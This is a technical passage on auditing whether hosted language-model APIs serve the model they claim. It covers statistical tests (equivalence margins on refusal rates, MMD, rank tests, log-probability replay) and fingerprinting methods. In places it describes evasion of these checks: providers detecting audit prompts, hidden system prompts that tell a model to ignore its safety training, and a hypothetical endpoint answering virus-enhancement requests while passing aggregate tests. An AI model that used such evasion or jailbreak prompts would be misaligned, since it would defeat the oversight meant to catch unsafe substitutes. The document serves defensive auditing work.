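The auditor starts by assuming that the endpoint differs from the reference by at least m, and passes it only if the data contradict this assumption. To test this, the auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference Δ and checks that the whole interval lies between −m and +m. An endpoint that differs by exactly m has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

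Take a margin of two points on Heron's refusal rate. The auditor sends the same harmful prompts to the reference and the endpoint and compares the results prompt by prompt. Let b be the number that only the reference refused and c the number that only the endpoint refused, out of n prompts. The estimated drop in refusals and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-\hat\Delta^2\right)}$$

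and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. In the first audit below, the reference refused 4,800 of 5,000 prompts and the endpoint 4,750. The drop is 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.35.

| Prompts | Reference refused | Endpoint refused | b and c | 90% interval for the drop | Equality test | Two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 4,750 | 175 and 125 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | Difference found (p = 0.5%) | Equivalent |
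| 500 | 480 | 475 | 18 and 13 | −0.8 to 2.8 points | No difference found (p = 47%) | Undecided |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 4,650 | 225 and 75 | 2.4 to 3.6 points | Difference found (p below 0.1%) | Drop exceeds the margin |

An auditor who used only the equality test would flag the endpoint in the first row and clear the one in the second. With the margin, the auditor would pass the first endpoint and need more prompts to decide on the second.

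The number of prompts needed depends on how often the two disagree on individual prompts. If d is that share and the true refusal rates are equal, an 80% chance of passing requires about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

prompts. With 6% disagreement and a two-point margin, that is about 1,300. Halving the margin quadruples the number. If the endpoint really refuses one point less, the auditor needs about 3,700, because the true value is closer to the margin. Singh gives the same formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, but that yields only about a 60% chance of passing, since the interval has to clear the margin on both sides.

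Overall scores give little idea of how much two models disagree. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, Singh found that the share of questions that only one model got right was typically about five times the difference in their scores. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. An auditor planning a test should therefore estimate disagreement from a small trial run.

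The margin should depend on the consequences of a difference, which vary with the purpose of the test. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points to compare models' scores in the two languages. Four models had detectable gaps of up to 4.8 points, but their scores still counted as equivalent. That margin may be fine for puzzles, but if a model refuses 96% of harmful requests, a ten-point drop would raise the share it answers from 4% to 14%.

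### Dangerous differences inside the margin

A statistically detectable difference does not always matter for safety. An endpoint can be just as safe as the reference even if it uses more bulleted lists or begins its refusals with different words. More seriously, an endpoint can pass an equivalence test of average behavior while failing badly on a few important requests.

The endpoint in the first row of the table could be an example. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 prompts ask how to make a virus more dangerous. The reference refuses all 50, and the endpoint answers all 50. On the other prompts, 125 changes in each direction cancel out. The overall drop is the 1.0 point in the table, so the endpoint passes if the allowed margin is two points.

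Separate results for each dangerous subject would expose this failure. For these subjects, the auditor can also set a stricter limit on lost refusals than on extra ones, since answering a dangerous question about a virus is usually worse than refusing a harmless one. Rare subjects need additional prompts because the handful in a general test set gives a very wide interval.

Sending more prompts can't completely rule out rare failures. If the auditor sends n independent prompts and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 5,000 prompts that is 0.06%, or 6,000 dangerous answers in ten million similar requests. And if the endpoint misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, even a very large test set will miss the problem unless it includes that phrase.

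## Compare an endpoint's answers with the reference

After getting a reference and a list of acceptable configurations, the auditor sends the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint and judges whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

Gao and colleagues worked out such a test for language models. Let π(x) be the probability of choosing prompt x from the auditor's set, and let P and Q be the answer distributions of the reference and the endpoint, as before. The hypotheses are

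$$H_0:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x)=\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for all } x,y$$

$$H_1:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x)\neq\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for some } x,y$$

The factor π(x) limits the claim to prompts the auditor might use. A difference on any other prompt doesn't count.

The main difficulty is the number of possible answers. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers. No auditor could estimate the probability of each, and two samples of longer answers may have no answer in common. The test therefore has to measure how similar answers are, not only whether they are identical.

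### The maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two answers. Gao and colleagues had the best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here L is the maximum length, and the term in the sum is 1 if the tokens at position i match and 0 otherwise. The software pads shorter answers with a special token.

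The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups:

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

The three terms are the average similarity between two reference answers, between two endpoint answers, and between one answer from each. If P and Q are the same, these averages are equal, so the result is zero.

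Take one prompt with two-token answers. The reference returns AB, AB and AC, and the endpoint returns AB, AD and AD. Among the reference answers, the two ABs match in both positions and score 2, while AC scores 1 with each AB. The mean is 4/3, or 1.333. The endpoint's three pairs also score 2, 1 and 1, with the same mean. The nine pairs with one answer from each group score 11 in total, a mean of 1.222, which doubles to 2.444. The estimated MMD is

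$$1.333+1.333-2.444=0.222$$

The auditor can use a permutation test to find out whether 0.222 is large. If the null hypothesis is true, it is pure chance which three of the six answers came from the endpoint, so all 20 ways of assigning three to the endpoint and three to the reference were equally likely. All six answers begin with A, so only the second letters matter.

| Second letters in the two groups | Number of splits | Estimated MMD |
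|---|---|---|
| BBB and CDD | 2 | 1.333 |
| BBC and BDD | 6 | 0.222 |
| BBD and BCD | 12 | −0.333 |

The real data are one of the six splits in the middle row. Eight of the 20 splits score at least 0.222, so the p-value is 8/20, or 0.4, and the auditor has no evidence of a difference. (The estimate can be negative because it leaves out the comparison of each answer with itself. Over all 20 splits it averages zero.)

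Three answers per side could not have shown a significant difference. Even if the reference had always returned AB and the endpoint always AD, the p-value would have been 2/20, or 10%, because two of the 20 possible splits (the real one and its mirror image) would differ that much. With four answers per side there are 70 splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

In a real audit, the software compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results over prompts. It can't try every possible split of the answers, so it tries perhaps 1,000 at random. Instead of this permutation test, an auditor with a local copy of the model can draw both groups of answers from the copy many times and see how large the MMD gets by chance. The permutation test needs no extra reference answers, so it also works with answers saved before a model was retired, or with a closed model's API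 as the reference.

### What the Hamming kernel misses

With the Hamming kernel, the MMD is equal to the sum of squared differences in token frequencies at each position:

$$\text{MMD}=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\big(P(y_i=v)-Q(y_i=v)\big)^2$$

The test therefore doesn't account for which tokens occur together. If a reference returns AB half the time and CD the other half, and an endpoint returns AD and CB equally often, they never give the same answer. But the letter frequencies at each position are the same for both, so the MMD is zero. Real models are unlikely to differ this neatly, but the example shows that a Hamming MMD of zero doesn't prove that two distributions are equal.

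Some kernels have no such blind spot, but they need more data. One scores a pair of texts 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. On the Wikipedia prompts described below, it detected a 4-bit copy in 5% of simulated audits, no higher than the false-alarm rate, while the Hamming kernel detected it in 93%. Another kernel, which compares every substring of the two answers, was very slow to compute.

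The same approach works for behaviour other than text. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and compares how often the reference and the endpoint choose each one. It also uses a squared distance between frequencies as its statistic, and a permutation test to check whether the difference is statistically significant.

### How often the test detects a changed model

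Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered. The reference was the model at 32-bit precision and temperature 1. The altered versions were 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies, and a copy with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. Each simulated audit used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two versions compared, with at most 50 tokens per answer. Each prompt was an instruction to continue a 100-character excerpt from a Wikipedia article in one of five languages.

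The median power was 77.4% at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. When the researchers compared models with themselves, the test flagged 4% to 7% of audits. It had little power against 16-bit copies, but this is a minor limitation because most providers serve models at 16 bits or less. For the other versions, power depended heavily on the model.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked copy |
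|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% |

The choice of prompts also mattered. In one comparison, an 8-bit copy was detected in 11% of audits with English Wikipedia prompts and in 100% with French ones. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for which prompts work best, such as creative tasks being harder to test than programming. A mixture of prompts is therefore safer than a single type, and using more prompts raised the test's power.

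Many APIs return plain text without marking where each token ends, so the auditor has to compare characters, which weakens the test. Power against the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, and reaching 96% took 50 answers per prompt. The test still detected every swap between model families. For swaps between different Llama models, power ranged from 53% to 100%.

The test can flag an endpoint even when its weights are right. It nearly always detected an endpoint running at temperature 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, so an endpoint that ignores the requested temperature will probably fail. The auditor also has to check that both models receive exactly the same input. Serving software wraps each prompt in a template, and the standard template for Llama 3.1 included the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that the APIs reported a different number of prompt tokens from their local copy,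 and matched the counts by switching to Llama 3's template. Comparing token counts takes a few minutes and can prevent a false accusation.

### Llama endpoints in summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all serving one of four Llama models. They accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights as legitimate, so an endpoint failed a test only if it differed significantly from both. They set the significance level at 1%, made it stricter when they used several sets of prompts, and repeated each test on ten samples. An endpoint failed overall if it failed at least half of the repeats.

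Eleven endpoints failed: four each from Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. All the endpoints from Azure, DeepInfra, Replicate, Together.ai and Anyscale passed, though Anyscale had only one in the test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results may not describe the current endpoints, because the companies have had more than two years to change their software and models.

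Because the MMD is a distance, it can also help the auditor judge how serious a difference is. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B also solved 6% of a set of programming problems, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. But endpoints that failed the test did not always give worse answers. Amazon's Llama 3 8B failed too, yet it solved 19% of the same problems, and its reference solved 17%. The test could not show why an endpoint differed or, if the wrong model was answering, which model it was. Fingerprint libraries address the second question.

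The passes need as much care as the failures. Under the audit's stricter rules, the test would have caught a 4-bit copy of any of the four models practically every time. For an 8-bit copy, the power was at least 92% for the two 70B models, 12% for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for Llama 3 8B. A pass for one of the small models was therefore almost no evidence against 8-bit quantization. Together.ai had in fact disclosed that it quantized models, and all of its endpoints passed. (Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together.ai. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

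### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The MMD test needs repeated answers to the same prompt, and a provider might notice someone asking the same question ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the reference model, scores all 101 answers, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks.

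If the endpoint serves the same model under the same settings, its answer comes from the same distribution as the other 100. When all 101 answers are ranked by score, the endpoint's answer therefore has a 1/101 chance of landing in each place, whatever the prompt and whatever the score measures. The software breaks ties at random. Over many prompts, the endpoint's ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, should be spread evenly.

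The choice of score affects only the test's power. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores and chose one called log-rank. For each token in an answer, the local copy lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the software records the token's position in that list. The score is the average of the logarithms of these positions. A different model tends to produce tokens further down the local copy's list, so its answers' scores are often among the highest of the 101.

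The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. With n prompts, let r₁ to rₙ be the rescaled ranks in increasing order, and let eᵢ be the value that the i-th of them would have if they were spread perfectly evenly. The test computes

$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-e_i)^2+\frac{1}{12n},\qquad e_i=\frac{i-0.5}{n}$$

For four prompts, perfectly even ranks are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give the smallest possible test statistic, 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.51. An endpoint serving the reference model produces a value above about 0.46 less than 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would flag an endpoint with the second set of ranks.

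Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with the MMD test by simulating providers that used a quantized copy for some share of requests, from none to all. With 100 requests per audit, the rank test used 100 prompts from real conversations, and the MMD test used ten prompts ten times each. The table gives each test's power averaged over all those shares.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
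| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |

The rank test did better than the MMD test on the 4-bit copies, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test was much use against 8-bit copies, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score about 5% in this table by chance. The rank test was best at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. Its average power against them was 86% to 90%, compared with 75% to 82% for the MMD test.

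When Zhu and colleagues tested real providers, the two methods mostly agreed. The exception was a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, which the MMD test flagged in every audit and the rank test flagged in 19%. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the Hamming kernel found hardly any matches. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of audits.

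The same experiments suggest that the tests raise more false alarms than their nominal rate of about 5%. When the same model ran on a different type of processor, the rank test flagged 6% to 9% of audits and the MMD test flagged 8% to 14%. An auditor who doesn't know the provider's hardware should first run the local copy on two kinds of processor and see how often the test flags it.

The rank test's main drawback is that it needs the reference model's token probabilities. Getting them normally requires running a local copy of the model, although *AgentProv* notes that an API that returns the probabilities would also work. A large open-weight model can be expensive to run. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the smallest setup in the official guide for Kimi K2 at its full context length has 16 data-centre processors. Zhu and colleagues also did not test whether a provider could recognise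 their natural-looking prompts as an audit.

### Where text-only checks fail

Cai and colleagues tested several text-only methods for detecting the kinds of substitution a provider might make to cut costs. They began with classifiers, programs trained to recognise which model wrote a text. Earlier research had reported about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart, and about 80% for larger and smaller models in one family. Cai and colleagues trained four classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

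This does not contradict the MMD test's success with some 8-bit copies. The classifier judged each answer without seeing others to the same prompt. Suppose Heron begins its answer to one question with "The" 60% of the time and its 8-bit copy does so 50% of the time. Nobody could tell from one answer which version wrote it, but the difference would show up over several hundred answers.

Asking a model its name was even less effective at detecting quantization. Cai and colleagues asked several models and their 8-bit copies who they were, 500 times each. The answers gave at most the family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. The models answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also change the answer by adding "You are LLaMA" to the system prompt, although a Mistral model sometimes named its real developer anyway. The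 right name is therefore very weak evidence that an endpoint serves the expected model, though a wrong name may be worth investigating.

Cai and colleagues also tested the MMD method. On smaller models with 8-bit quantization, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, far below the median of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. That median is higher partly because it also covers 4-bit and watermarked copies, and includes two 70B models whose 8-bit copies the test always caught. For 8-bit copies of small models, the two papers largely agree. Gao and colleagues found a power of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma 2 9B. Their result for Llama 3 8B was an exception at 79%, but it fell to 30% when they compared characters. An auditor should therefore look up the power for the model and change in question instead of relying on the median.

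Mixing models weakens the test further. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that answered some requests with a 70B model and the rest with its 8-bit copy. When the copy answered 20% of requests, the power dropped to about 5%. The reason lies in how the MMD shrinks. If a provider uses substitute A for a fraction f of requests, the endpoint's distribution is (1 − f)P + fA, and its distance from the reference is

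$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=f^2\,\text{MMD}(P,A)$$

At f = 0.2, only 4% of the original distance remains, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. Detection is harder still when the test must allow for the range of settings an honest provider might use. In that case, *API-TAIL* found that neither the MMD test nor the rank test could detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

### Comparing token probabilities

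If the endpoint returns log probabilities, an auditor with a local copy of the model can make a more direct check. The auditor gives the copy the same prompt and the endpoint's answer so far, then compares the probabilities that the copy and the endpoint gave to the next token. Suppose the copy gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, which is a log probability of −0.105. If the endpoint reports −0.108, rounding may explain the difference. If it reports −0.223 (80%), and similar gaps appear at many other tokens, rounding is an unlikely explanation. This comparison can reveal a difference even when the copy and the endpoint choose the same token.

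Exact agreement with the reference is too much to expect. Cai and colleagues compared log probabilities from two serving programs and two types of processor, and found small differences even in the first few tokens. They also compared whole answers from various APIs with those from local copies at temperature 0, and none of 100 prompts produced an exact match. They still consider log probabilities the strongest check that software alone can provide. But they measured how stable the values were, not how often the check detects a substituted model, so its statistical power can't be compared with that of the text-only tests.

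A provider can defeat the check by running the real model only for prompts that look like an audit, or by not returning log probabilities. Seven of the nine models tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) returned none. Providers that do return log probabilities may limit how many, and *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a maximum of 20 per token at Google and five at Alibaba.

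If both endpoints return log probabilities, the auditor doesn't need a local copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token from each endpoint many times and compares the average log probabilities with a permutation test. The same method also works for monitoring one endpoint over time.

If the endpoint returns only text, a local copy of the reference model can still supply its probabilities for that text. Gao and colleagues found that tests using these probabilities beat two-sample tests with fewer than about 1,000 answers, but did worse with more. They suspect this is because they could compute probabilities only for the answers they had seen, which biased the result.

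Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, got much more out of the returned text by controlling the randomness. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number g(v), scaled by the temperature T, to each token's score s(v) and taking the highest total:

$$\hat v=\arg\max_v\,[\,s(v)+T\,g(v)\,]$$

The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who uses the same seed and sampling method as the provider can work out which token the endpoint should have chosen. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.2. Adding each random number to its token's score gives 2.3 and 2.2, so the auditor expects the first token. If the endpoint returned the second, the gap of 0.1 might be due to rounding, but a gap of 3 would be very hard to explain that way.

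In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. Averaging the gaps separated 4-bit copies from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Differences in hardware and software made small changes harder to find. For one Qwen model, switching to another honest serving program had about as much effect as storing the memory at 8 bits, so the auditor had to decide whether to accept that program.

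Few commercial providers are likely to share their seeds and sampling code. Sampling at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so an auditor can already use this method on open-weight models whose endpoints apply that setting. At other temperatures, the auditor can instead use the average log probability of the returned tokens, but this test needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization. It is also easy to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a 4-bit copy's temperature until its average matched the original's, this test did little better than chance, while the shared-seed method still worked.

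### Needs, costs and blind spots

The costs below are those of the experiments described above, apart from the price of running a local copy.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Text from the endpoint | A few requests | Size, precision and version; a system prompt can change the answer |
| Text classifier | Many labelled answers from each candidate model | 10,000 training answers per version | Quantized copies |
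| MMD test | Text from the endpoint and the reference, with repeated answers to each prompt | About 250 answers per side; under $1 per audit in 2024 | 8-bit copies of many small models; mixed models; harmless formatting can set it off |
| Rank test | Text from the endpoint; a reference with token probabilities | 100 requests and 10,000 reference answers | 8-bit copies; low rates of substitution |
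| Log probabilities from the endpoint | Log probabilities and a local copy | One pass through the copy per answer | Endpoints that withhold them; providers that recognise an audit |
| Replay with a shared seed or at temperature 0 | Text, a local copy and matching settings | About 300 tokens for a 4-bit copy; up to 5,000 for subtler changes | Small changes when hardware or software differs; providers that recognise an audit |

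## Identify a model from its answers

Fingerprinting can suggest which model produced an endpoint's answers, while a comparison test can show only that the endpoint differs from its reference. A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models. The auditor looks for a match in a library of fingerprints from known models. Most fingerprints can be collected through ordinary API requests, so the method also works for closed models.

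The first step is enrolment. The auditor sends a set of questions, called probes, to an endpoint they trust and stores a summary of the answers under the model's name. They then send the same probes to the endpoint under test and look for the closest entry in the library. If each summary is a list of numbers, the software can measure closeness by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,x)=\frac{\sum_i u_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

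Suppose the library contains (4, 3) for Heron and (0, 5) for a second invented model, Egret. An endpoint whose answers give (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 to Heron and 0.80 to Egret, so the software identifies the model as Heron.

The software would also name Heron if the endpoint ran a new model that nobody had enrolled. It therefore needs to be able to return "unknown" when nothing in the library is close enough. An auditor who only wants to verify a claimed name can skip the ranking and check whether the similarity to that model is high enough.

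### Questions that models answer differently

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) designed *LLMmap* for security testers who want to know which model an application uses before they attack it. The method sends eight probes and identifies the model from its answers. One probe is "Bonjour, how are you doing today? ¿Qué tal?", because models differ in which language they answer in. Another asks for the size of the model's training dataset. Models often give a made-up figure, but each tends to make it up in its own way, so a false answer can be as useful as a true one for identifying the model.

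A good probe gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt and settings. Pasquini and colleagues chose their probes from about 50 candidates, repeatedly adding the one that raised accuracy most. They collected answers from 42 models under many system prompts and settings, and trained a small neural network to convert each set of eight answers into a fingerprint of 384 numbers. They tested the network with system prompts and settings they had not used in training.

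| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name one of the 42 models, with a classifier trained on all of them | 95.3% |
| Name one of the 42 models by its closest match in the library | 91.1% |
| Name a model enrolled after the network was trained | 81.3% |
| Decide whether a model is in the library at all | 82.3% |

An auditor can expect accuracy closer to 81% than to 95%, because new models appear constantly and few auditors will retrain the network for each one. A single similarity threshold did not work for deciding when to answer "unknown", because typical distances differ between model families. Pasquini and colleagues instead trained a second classifier on the whole set of distances, including their average, minimum and spread. Half of its test cases were models missing from the library, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

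Many of LLMmap's errors came from confusing closely related models. It recognised Llama 3 70B only about 85% of the time, mainly because it confused the model with versions that other companies had trained further. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether LLMmap could identify the parents of 22 derived models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in five cases and among the top three in 11. This task is harder than the original one, and the paper proposes a rival method.

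LLMmap also sends the model a question about how to build a bomb, because models word their refusals differently. Before comparing refusals, the auditor should check that the refusal came from the model and not from a safety filter or a fallback model.

### A prompt made for one model

In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) begin with an ordinary request, "Write a random string composed of 4 digits." They add apparently meaningless text that makes one particular model return a number they chose in advance. Other models should return different numbers.

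The software finds the extra text by repeatedly replacing parts of it and keeping changes that make the chosen number more likely. This search needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor can prepare such a prompt only for an open-weight model.

A model that picked N digits at random would match the target with probability 10⁻ᴺ. In practice, the extra text can reveal the target. When the search excluded only digits, one string contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and a different model responded with the target, 4713. Excluding number words as well helps prevent this. For prompts made for Llama 2 7B, the rate of false matches was 3.82% without any exclusions and 0.13% with the full exclusion list.

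In the main test with four digits, Llama 2 7B returned the target 95.2% of the time, with a false-match rate of 0.2%. With five digits the false-match rate was only 0.001%, but the model itself returned the target just 76.8% of the time. Using several four-digit prompts is a better way to reduce errors. If an auditor sends three and requires at least two hits, the chance of recognising the right model is

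$$3(0.952)^2(0.048)+(0.952)^3\approx 99.3\%$$

and the chance of a false match is about one in 80,000. Both figures assume that the three prompts succeed or fail independently. A hidden system prompt could disrupt all of them at once, and Gubri and colleagues found that some system prompts did make the method unreliable.

The method distinguishes models of different sizes well. Prompts that produced the target answer from a model with 7 billion weights never produced it from the 13-billion-weight version. But a model can still give the target answer after minor changes, so getting that answer doesn't rule them out.

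### What a model knows

Different models make different mistakes about obscure facts. Suppose an auditor asks what year a small railway station opened. The correct answer is 1891, but Heron returns 1887 every time and Egret returns 1902. An endpoint that returns 1887 is behaving like Heron, and the auditor can see this without knowing the correct year.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for facts near the edge of a model's knowledge. Well-known facts are little use because most models give the same answer. In a test of four models, other models matched the reference model on 78% to 96% of questions about well-known facts. Very obscure facts don't work either, because the reference model repeated its earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time. On facts between these extremes, the reference model repeated its earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the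 same answers 44% to 79% of the time.

To build the test, the software asks the reference model to propose names and numerical facts, then asks about each one under several settings. It keeps only questions that get a consistent answer. It then asks them all once more and counts how often the model disagrees with itself. From that count it calculates p₀, a cautious upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, at 99% confidence. If k of the endpoint's n usable answers differ from the stored ones, the p-value is

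$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{n-j}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method kept 224 questions, and the model's own answers varied on 1.3% of them, or about three. The upper limit on that rate is about 4.4%. For an endpoint that answered all 224, the test would need at least 16 mismatches to flag it at the 5% level. An endpoint serving the real model could therefore produce occasional mismatches without being flagged, but a substitute that differed on only a dozen answers would also pass.

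Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial endpoints against one another. They excluded substitutions by a model from a higher price tier, since a provider would gain nothing from them. The method caught all 155 remaining substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints. With only 16 such tests, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Another 28 tests in September 2026 also raised no false alarms, which lowers the limit to about 7% if all 44 tests are independent. A single audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting enrolment.

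Fang and colleagues also tried several methods on five models with added system prompts, different temperatures and, in some cases, retrieved documents. They counted an endpoint as honest if it ran the right model, whichever of these settings it used.

| Method | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-boundary questions | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
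| MMD test | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

The inventors of one of the methods ran this comparison, and they had chosen that method's questions because the answers stay stable when settings change. The MMD test is also bound to react to a new system prompt. Still, the results show how badly a general-purpose test can do when the auditor doesn't know an endpoint's system prompt.

How much a model knows also gives a rough idea of its size, because smaller models can store fewer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used 93 open-weight models to work out how performance on increasingly rare facts relates to the number of weights. When it estimated each model's size using the relationship found in the other models, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. If an endpoint is supposed to serve a model with 70 billion weights, an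 estimate of 30 billion would therefore be unremarkable, but an estimate of 7 billion would deserve a closer look.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also compares which rare facts two models know and how often they give the same wrong answer. Two separately trained models may both learn a correct date from the same encyclopedia, but they are less likely to give the same wrong date. Shared errors therefore suggest a common origin. According to the paper, this comparison can distinguish models built on the same weights from a successor trained from scratch, even for closed models.

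### Random numbers that are not random

When asked for a random number, a language model usually gives some numbers more often than others. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used this bias to fingerprint 165 models. It gave them ten tasks, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. One was "Name a random number between 1 and 100", and others asked for a colour, an animal, a city or a coin flip. In the median case, a model's most common answer accounted for 71% of its replies. Because each reply is a single word or number, the whole survey of about 326,000 replies cost $34.44.

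Bruckner compares two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Here p(v) and q(v) are the shares of each model's replies that give answer v. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. If 90% of Heron's replies are "heads" and 50% of an endpoint's are, the divergence is about 0.15. The software averages the divergence over all the tasks and flags the endpoint if the average is too high.

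With the full set of probes, the method missed 7.3% of substitutes at a threshold set so that the false-alarm rate was also 7.3%. With about 120 requests, both rates rose to 10.6%. Naming an unfamiliar model's family was much harder, and the method got it right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

The error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Bruckner represented an honest endpoint by comparing two halves of the same model's answers, collected over the same period. A real audit compares answers from different endpoints, often with different software and system prompts. Gubri and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B always gave "4529" as its random four-digit string under its default system prompt, but "8273" under a marketing prompt. Three other models all answered "1234". Forty kinds of probe are less vulnerable to such coincidences than one, but a hidden system prompt could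 change the answers to many of them at once.

Bruckner also had to exclude models whose reasoning users can't switch off, because the method needs an immediate answer. This seriously limits the method, since many leading models now reason before they reply.

A related method, FLIPS (Richardeau and colleagues, 2026), looks for bias in longer random sequences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, which uses random answers to look for partial substitution, says that FLIPS trains a classifier to recognise particular deployment configurations. FLIPS could therefore help distinguish two endpoints that run the same model differently.

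### Hardware and precision

The rounding differences between processors and serving programs can also help identify the system running a model. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, uses them to infer the type of processor, the software and the numerical precision. With full access to the model, the method distinguished processors with 84% to 100% accuracy. With access only to inputs and outputs, its accuracy was at best about three times that of guessing, which would mean being right half the time if there were six equally likely processors.

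If a comparison test fails and the answers appear to come from an unexpected type of processor, the auditor can rerun the reference on that type before accusing the provider of changing the weights.

### Watermarked reasoning summaries

Some reasoning models show users only a short summary of their reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that the provider give these summaries a watermark that identifies the model. A trusted auditor would prepare the watermark before the service starts.

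For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to select about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small set of extra weights that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes a summary. The provider uses the extra weights only for summaries, so the answers themselves should hardly change. Later, the auditor counts the selected tokens in a summary and calculates

$$Z=\frac{C-\mu}{\sigma}$$

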